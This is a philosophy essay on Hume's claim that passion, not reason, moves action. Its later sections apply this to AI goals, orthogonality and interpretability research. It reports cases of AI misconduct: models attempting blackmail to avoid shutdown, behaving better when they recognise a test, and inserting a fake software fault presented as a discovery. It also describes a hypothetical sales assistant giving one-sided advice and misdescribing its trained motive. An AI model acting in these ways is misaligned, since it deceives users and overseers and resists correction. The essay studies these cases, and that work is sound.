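This is convincing about means, but Hume's account of where desires start helps him less. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought ideas of future pleasure or pain produce the motivating passions only when we believe the pleasure or pain will come. Suppose a woman who has never heard of mangoes learns that they taste wonderful and begins to want one. A belief has given her a new desire, and if she reached that belief by reasoning, perhaps from how much she likes peaches, then reasoning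 led to the desire.

A Humean will say that she wanted pleasure all along. But she may have felt no desire for pleasure until she heard about the mango, and for Hume a passion is something a person feels. Beforehand, she had a readiness to want pleasant things once she believed in them. A rationalist can then suggest that people also have a readiness to want what they judge they have reason to pursue. Korsgaard said something similar in answer to the philosopher Bernard Williams, who had argued that motivation must come from something already in a person's psychology. She agreed, but thought that this could include a capacity to respond to reason.

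Hume's better defence is that reasoning works in the same way when it moves nobody. The woman could infer from similar evidence that a pebble weighs forty grams, and she would not want the pebble. Her reasoning would be no worse, so something besides reasoning must determine which of her beliefs lead to desires. This defence protects his thesis as long as the beliefs that move us always concern pleasure, pain or the objects of our instincts. The student's belief that she ought to revise may be an exception, and Hume cannot rule it out without examining cases like hers.

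### The same judgement in two people

His other reply would be to point to two students who both judge that they ought to revise, though only one does any work. Since they share the judgement, it can't explain the difference, and the obvious explanation is a desire that only one of them has. Pigden imagines a callous man who knows he could relieve someone's suffering by helping but doesn't care. In Pigden's view, the man is hard-hearted but needn't be making any mistake.

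The reply shows only that a judgement doesn't move everyone in all circumstances, which Korsgaard accepts. If two people follow the same proof and only one accepts the conclusion, because the other is tired or stubborn, we would not infer that a desire produced the first person's belief. Similarly, something may have stopped the idle student's judgement from having its usual effect.

Korsgaard would add that if the idle student really has a reason to revise, and sees that she has, then she is being irrational. This is plausible if there is another sign that something is wrong, such as depression or two days without sleep. Milevski (2016), in *Weakness of will and motivational internalism*, discusses the argument that such conditions can completely destroy a person's motivation while she still appreciates her moral reasons. If that happens, it refutes motive internalism, the view that Roskies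 attacked, but not Korsgaard's claim, which was only that reasons move people who are rational.

Suppose instead that the idle student is rested and cheerful, reasons well about everything else, and works hard at what she cares about. Calling her irrational then adds nothing to the fact that her judgement hasn't moved her. *Practical reason and the requirements of internalism* makes a related criticism of Korsgaard, that a Kantian reading of her requirement begs the question against Humeans about what rationality is. Critics also object that Hume supposes an unnoticed desire whenever someone acts on a judgement. The rationalist is open to the same objection for supposing an unnoticed irrationality whenever someone doesn't.

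A rationalist could also say that the idle student doesn't judge that she ought to revise, and is only repeating what her teachers tell her. This claim would need separate evidence too, such as evidence that she can't give any reason for revising.

### Reid and Kant

Thomas Reid, a Scottish contemporary of Hume, complained in his *Essays on the Active Powers of Man* (1788) that Hume used the word "passion" for everything that moves people to act, which made it easy to conclude that passion governs us. Reid said that everyone else calls a calm regard for one's good on the whole "reason". He also argued that only a creature with reason can form the idea of its good on the whole, since this requires comparing the present with the future.

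The complaint about words barely weakens Hume's argument, because he said how he was using them, and renaming the student's motive wouldn't tell us whether a judgement produced it. Reid's argument about the idea of one's good is more substantial. Hume could agree that forming the idea takes reasoning, but he would say that a person might form it correctly and still not care about their own good.

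Immanuel Kant, in his *Anthropology from a Pragmatic Point of View* (1798), distinguished affects from passions. An affect is a sudden feeling that overwhelms reflection, while a passion is an inclination that reason can control only with difficulty, if at all. Kant compared an affect to water bursting through a dam and a passion to a river wearing its bed deeper. He counted greed and the desire for revenge as passions, and thought they can exist alongside the calmest reflection. The shopkeeper who has avoided a supplier for twenty years could be an example.

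Kant therefore agreed with Hume that calmness is no sign that reason is motivating someone, but he rejected Hume's thesis. In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he described respect for the moral law as a feeling that reason itself produces. Someone who acts from respect has this feeling, but her motivation does not begin with it. As Russell notes, Kant saw a fundamental problem in explaining how reason could have such effects. He tried to solve it by distinguishing the world as we experience it from the world as it is in itself, but Kantians have since generally abandoned this solution.

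### Turning the charge round

Hume accused people who credit reason with moving them to act of mistaking a calm desire for reason. A rationalist can accuse Humeans of a different mistake. On this view, when the student acts on her judgement, the judgement produces a desire, and the desire moves her to act. The Humean finds the desire and looks no further, and so mistakes an effect of the judgement for the original cause of the action.

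Nagel's argument helps to explain why someone might make this mistake. If we can say that anyone who acts wanted to act, every action will seem to confirm that desire comes first. But Hume's original accusation showed only how people could go wrong if his thesis were true, and the rationalist's accusation has the same limitation. The student's judgement that she ought to revise may itself have come from a desire, perhaps from already caring about the result.

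In *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, Piper raises a different difficulty for Nagel by asking which present mental event causes a prudent action, and why the action happens when it does. All year the student has thought of herself as a person with a future, so that thought alone can't explain why she sat down to work at seven o'clock. Nagel could answer that she noticed at seven that she had a reason to start, and that this noticing is an event. A Humean would then ask why noticing it moved her.

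To show that reason can produce a calm desire, the rationalist needs a desire that arises because the person sees a reason for it, and that she would lose if she came to think the reason a bad one. Showing that reasoning came before the desire isn't enough, because Hume also thought that it often does. Nor is it enough to find a belief that changes behaviour without any help from desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Dennis Stampe's example of a tennis player who believes that serving in a certain way will make him double-fault. The thought makes him nervous, and he becomes disposed to serve that way. He doesn't want to double-fault, but nobody would say that reason moved him.

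Researchers could look for such desires in an experiment. They would first need students who showed no sign of caring about their results, or about anything good results might bring them. Some would hear a sound argument that they have reason to care about their future selves. Others would hear an equally vivid and friendly talk that contained a bad argument. The rationalist's explanation would become more credible if only the sound argument left students pleased by good marks and worried by bad ones, and if this concern disappeared when they met a convincing objection. Hume's explanation would become more credible if vividness and repetition affected the students' concern but the quality of the argument didn't.

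People can keep judging that a distant good is the greater one while their desire for it changes with nearness, novelty and habit. This gives Hume some support, because if the judgement produced the desire, we might expect the two to change together. A rationalist can reply that something interferes with the judgement's effect on desire, but would have to say in advance what interferes and when.

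Testing prudence may not give a decisive result. Hume thought people have a general appetite to good, so he could say that the sound argument had only shown the students what was good for them. A better test would use an end that promised the students no pleasure and appealed to none of the instincts Hume described. If a good argument made them want even that, a Humean might say that everyone has a standing desire to do whatever they have good reason to do. But that desire would be very hard to distinguish from what Korsgaard calls being rational. She and the Humean would still disagree about whether a person without it was making an error of reason, and no experiment could settle that disagreement.

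## Whether an AI's steady pursuit of a goal could be mistaken for reason

Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have their own version of the dispute between Hume and the rationalist, over whether a sufficiently intelligent machine would see that a pointless goal is not worth pursuing or would go on pursuing it with more skill. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defended his orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. He used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and a final goal is one that a system pursues for its own sake. He thought a machine could be highly skilled in this sense and want only to count the grains of sand on Boracay. He allowed a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

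Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018), in *AGI Safety Literature Review*, connect this thesis with Hume's claim that reason is the slave of the passions. They expect a highly intelligent system to use its intelligence to achieve its goals rather than conclude that they are pointless. Hume's remark about the scratched finger supports them, because if no preference is contrary to reason, good reasoning can't rule any out. But Hume also thought that custom, novelty and distance change passions without any argument, so a system could fit his thesis and still end up with different goals.

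Bostrom thought that Hume's theory supports the orthogonality thesis, but wrote that the thesis "does not presuppose it". Even if some beliefs can move us by themselves, a system might have standing desires strong enough to override those beliefs. It might also become extremely intelligent without acquiring them, or be so unlike us that nothing in it works like a belief or a desire. A rationalist can therefore accept the orthogonality thesis. *The domain of orthogonality*, a forum post, objects that if moral truths move anyone who grasps them, many combinations of intelligence and goals would be impossible. Bostrom's answer is that a system could plan brilliantly but still lack whatever it takes to grasp those truths fully.

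*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, another forum post, distinguishes the claim that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible from the claim that a highly intelligent system is about equally likely to have any goal. Bostrom's arguments support only the first. If he is right, a brilliant answer doesn't prove that the system has a sensible goal, but strange goals could still be rare.

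### Would an intelligent system examine its goals?

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the orthogonality thesis for what they call instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. They doubt it for general intelligence, which includes stepping back from a task to ask what matters. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may let the child win, or abandon the game for something more important. Müller and Cannon imagine a vastly improved Go program that works out that it could win by bribing its opponent, and that it can't win if someone switches it off. They see no reason why such a program couldn't also realise that some things matter more than Go.

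They consider the Humean reply that the program might realise this and not care. They answer that this reply needs a separate argument, and ask whether a superintelligent system without motivation is possible. But a Humean needn't suppose that the program lacks all motivation. It could be like Pigden's callous man, who doesn't care about the suffering in front of him but may care a great deal about other things, such as his dinner.

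Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that nobody can evaluate a goal without a standard. Suppose a system whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible considers whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its goal is still paperclips at that point, so it judges each option by how many paperclips it would produce, and nearly always keeps its goal. It might switch if a more powerful system threatened to destroy it if it refused and offered it 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it agreed. This argument fits Hume's view, since the reasoning only extends a concern the system already has. Häggström admits that moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true, leaves the matter partly unsettled.

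The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why an AI with the goal of making paperclips couldn't discover that ecosystems are worth more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if it switched for that reason, its goal must have been to make paperclips until something worthier turned up. This answer has the same fault as defining a desire as whatever moves a person. If we redescribe the goal whenever a system reasons its way out of it, then it is true only by definition that no system can do so.

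Häggström also suggests that people change their goals because they are confused about what they want, whereas the paperclip system is steadfast. The closest human example he gives is a heroin addict who robs his mother. In Hume's terms, the addict has a violent passion. The paperclip system weighs its options carefully and never wavers, so it looks much more like someone with a calm passion.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, argues that intelligence cannot be separated from values. Animals evolved to notice and learn what matters for their survival, so values are part of their intelligence from the start. He thinks any real intelligence needs values to tell it what to ignore. Even in chess, about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns give 30<sup>60</sup> sequences, or roughly 4 × 10<sup>88</sup>, which no computer could search. Large language models, such as those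 behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn from human writing, and Heylighen argues that they absorb human values along with human knowledge. If asked to design an efficient paperclip factory, such a model would not suggest using people as raw material.

This plausibly explains how current systems come to have their values, but it doesn't refute Bostrom. A chess program needs some way to tell promising moves from bad ones, but its standard need not concern anything except chess. Heylighen's argument also supports Hume. If intelligence can't work without values that pick out what matters, something other than reasoning contributes to every intelligent answer, however impartial it sounds.

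### Two different mistakes

Suppose a phone company trains an AI assistant to advise customers, and the training rewards it for selling long contracts. A customer says she may want to move abroad next year and asks which contract to choose. The assistant compares the monthly costs, gets the arithmetic right and recommends the two-year contract without mentioning her possible move.

The customer may think that no particular goal lies behind this advice, because it is calm and well argued. Her mistake fits an adapted version of Hume's argument:

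1. People who do not examine a system carefully judge what produced its answers by how the answers read.
2. An answer that only sets out sound reasoning, such as a proof, reads calmly.
3. An answer that serves a particular goal can read just as calmly.
4. So these people cannot tell from the text whether an answer serves a particular goal.
5. So they suppose that reasoning alone produced it.

The first premise is easier to accept than Hume's, because the customer has only the text to go on, whereas the reluctant student could examine her own mind. The third is also easier to accept, because Hume needed a desire that produces little feeling, but a developer can train a system to write in an even tone whatever is happening inside it. Like Hume's argument, this one explains how someone could overlook a goal but doesn't establish that the goal exists.

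Looking for signs of struggle wouldn't help the customer either. Bostrom objected to the term "AI drives" because it suggests a felt urge that willpower might resist. He pointed out that we wouldn't normally say people have a drive to fill in their tax returns, though doing so helps them avoid trouble.

A different mistake could occur if the customer asked the assistant why it recommended the long contract. It might answer that it had compared the options and concluded that this one was best for her. If it actually recommended the contract because it was trained to sell long ones, it would be describing a trained preference as a conclusion of reasoning.

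Hume's argument fits this mistake badly because it depends on two feelings being hard to tell apart, and nobody has established that a language model feels anything. A simpler explanation is that people usually present their recommendations as conclusions, and the system learned from what people write. The shoppers who explained their choice of stockings may have similarly relied on common assumptions. Heylighen suspects that language models make up plausible explanations for their responses without reconstructing what produced them. It is also unclear whether such a system has a false belief about itself or only produces a false sentence.

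These two mistakes need different evidence because either can happen without the other. The customer can overlook the goal even if the assistant never describes its motives, and the assistant can give a false account of itself to an engineer who knows how the company trained it and isn't fooled.

### What a model can report about itself

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, tested how a model's reports depend on what happens inside it. Their method, the Jacobian lens, calculates how a small change in the model's internal activity would affect the words it produces, then and later, averaged over 1,000 prompts. This gives a pattern of activity for each word in the model's vocabulary. When the pattern for "spider" is active, the model is disposed to produce that word if the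 occasion arises, even if it never does. The J-space is the part of the model's activity made up of these patterns.

In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. The pattern for "soccer" was active just before the answer, and when they swapped it for the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". In a larger test, they extracted the model's whole representation of each item and divided it into the part inside the J-space and the rest. Swapping the J-space part put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the rest. Yet the J-space part accounted for only about 6 or 7% of the representation's variance. So the model's reports do depend on its internal representations, but on a small part of them.

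That part does not always control behaviour. In another experiment, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then said the passage was in French, but when asked to continue it, wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the swap changed the reported language on essentially every trial and hardly affected the continuations.

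This is the clearest evidence that a model could misdescribe what determines its own output. If the phone assistant's preference for long contracts works as the Spanish did, its explanation could depend on representations unrelated to the recommendation. But the experiment involved identifying a language, and the researchers created the mismatch themselves, so we can't infer from it how often a model misdescribes a preference when nobody has interfered.

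Asking a question can also change what a model can report. When the model continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right places, though no numbers appeared in the J-space. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, numbers did appear, and replacing those in the forties with ones in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same replacement didn't change where the model broke its lines. A correct answer about line length therefore wouldn't show that the model had used the number it reported to break its lines.

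In other tasks, what the model could report did determine its answer. Given the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", it answered 8. When researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the J-space, it answered 6. Similar swaps on 50 such questions produced the expected new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. According to Anthropic, Claude still interacted normally when researchers blocked the J-space, but it lost its higher-order abilities.

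Gurnee and colleagues also trained a model to state ethical principles when interrupted and asked to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted it, though they had not trained that directly. Removing the new representations from the J-space largely undid the improvement. A model's stated principles can therefore share a source with its conduct, so it would be wrong to dismiss all such statements as invented.

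The accuracy of the phone assistant's explanation may thus depend on whether its preference works through the J-space or bypasses it. Gurnee and colleagues warn that a sufficiently practised misaligned behaviour might bypass it. Hume similarly thought that people are least likely to notice a desire that has become a settled principle of action.

### What the text leaves out

The same researchers looked for influences that a model's text doesn't reveal. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that he plans to shut the assistant down that day. Before the model wrote anything, "leverage" and "threat" were active in the J-space, along with "fake" and "fictional". The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, and in 71% of them it stated in its reasoning that the situation was a test.

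The researchers then removed the patterns for words such as "fake" and "test scenario". The model now called the situation a test in only 3% of runs, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180. Recognising the test had evidently helped prevent blackmail. A reader of the original runs where the model didn't mention a test might have attributed its good conduct to moral principle alone. Principle may well have mattered too, since the model still refused in 93% of runs after the change, often because it judged blackmail wrong whatever its situation.

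An example from Claude Opus 4.6 comes closer to showing emotion beneath calm text. After failing to find a fault in some software, the model decided to insert a fake one and present it as a discovery. "Panic" became active at the comma where the model changed course, and "fake" became active before the model had written any word suggesting deception. The J-space can therefore contain signs of emotion that are absent from the text, but the example doesn't show whether the panic contributed to the decision.

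Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, tested whether such representations affect what a model does. They had Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, and identified a pattern in its internal activity for each emotion. They also asked the model to choose between 64 activities, two at a time, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo score, the rating used in chess. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, and helping to defraud elderly people scored 583.

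When the researchers strengthened the pattern for "blissful" while the model read about half of the activities, those activities gained an average of 212 points. Strengthening "hostile" lowered their scores by an average of 303. On the usual Elo scale, if the model had been equally likely to choose either of two activities, its chance of choosing one would rise to about 77% if that activity gained 212 points, or fall to about 15% if it lost 303. The model's preferences can therefore shift substantially without any new argument, though these shifts are much smaller than the gap between being trusted and defrauding the elderly.

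*Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026), a critique of this research, reports a larger effect on behavior. In a simulated company, strengthening the pattern for "desperate" and suppressing "calm" raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, and the opposite change reduced it to zero. Gurnee and colleagues found a starting rate of zero, so the two sets of figures aren't directly comparable. But both count against Heylighen's view that models trained on respectable human writing will not produce unethical responses.

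The blackmail rates show that emotion representations can change a model's behaviour, and the case of the fake fault shows that one can be active when the text gives no sign of it. So it is plausible that such a representation could influence a model even when its text is calm. But desperation beneath calm text would be more like a hidden violent passion than a calm one. The phone assistant is a better parallel to a calm passion, because it could favour long contracts without anything like agitation inside it.

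### Is there a passion, or even a goal?

A pattern that represents an emotion is not necessarily the model's own emotion. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear and attribute it to a user or a fictional character. Strengthening the pattern may change the text only because the model uses it to predict what frightened people write. To show that the model itself has the emotion, researchers would need to find a state that tracks the model's own history and circumstances. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* adds that emotions in living things reorganise attention, motivation and the speed of decisions, while the patterns in Claude change its output without doing this.

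None of this research establishes that a model feels anything. Sofroniew and colleagues say their findings don't imply subjective experience, and Gurnee and colleagues take no position on it. Hugging Face's *J-Space*, an article explaining the method, notes that the results don't show that Claude lacks experiences either. A goal that nobody feels would not be a passion in Hume's sense. On a dispositional account of desire, though, the phone assistant could still want to sell long contracts.

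The Jacobian lens finds only concepts that correspond to single items in the model's vocabulary, and Gurnee and colleagues think it captures the underlying structure only approximately. Both Anthropic studies examined the company's own models, so other systems may work differently.

Some systems may have no steady goal to overlook. Heylighen argues that a language model's values depend on the prompt, and that it will give answers that imply inconsistent values. Sofroniew and colleagues found no persistent activity in Claude that amounts to a lasting emotional state. The patterns they found followed the emotion relevant at each point in the text, though the model can use earlier text to track a character's state. But a lasting goal needn't depend on a lasting emotion. Training could dispose the phone assistant to favour long contracts in every conversation, even if nothing in it stayed active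 between conversations.

The company could test this by giving the assistant customers who would plainly be better off with a short contract, and by rewording the same question. If the assistant kept recommending long contracts and found new reasons each time, a trained preference would be the likely explanation, however calm the reasons sounded. If its advice changed with the wording, it might have no steady goal. If it recommended whatever suited each customer, its advice would deserve more trust, but Hume would still say that reasoning alone hadn't produced it. The assistant would also need something that made the customer's interests count, and training could have supplied that too.
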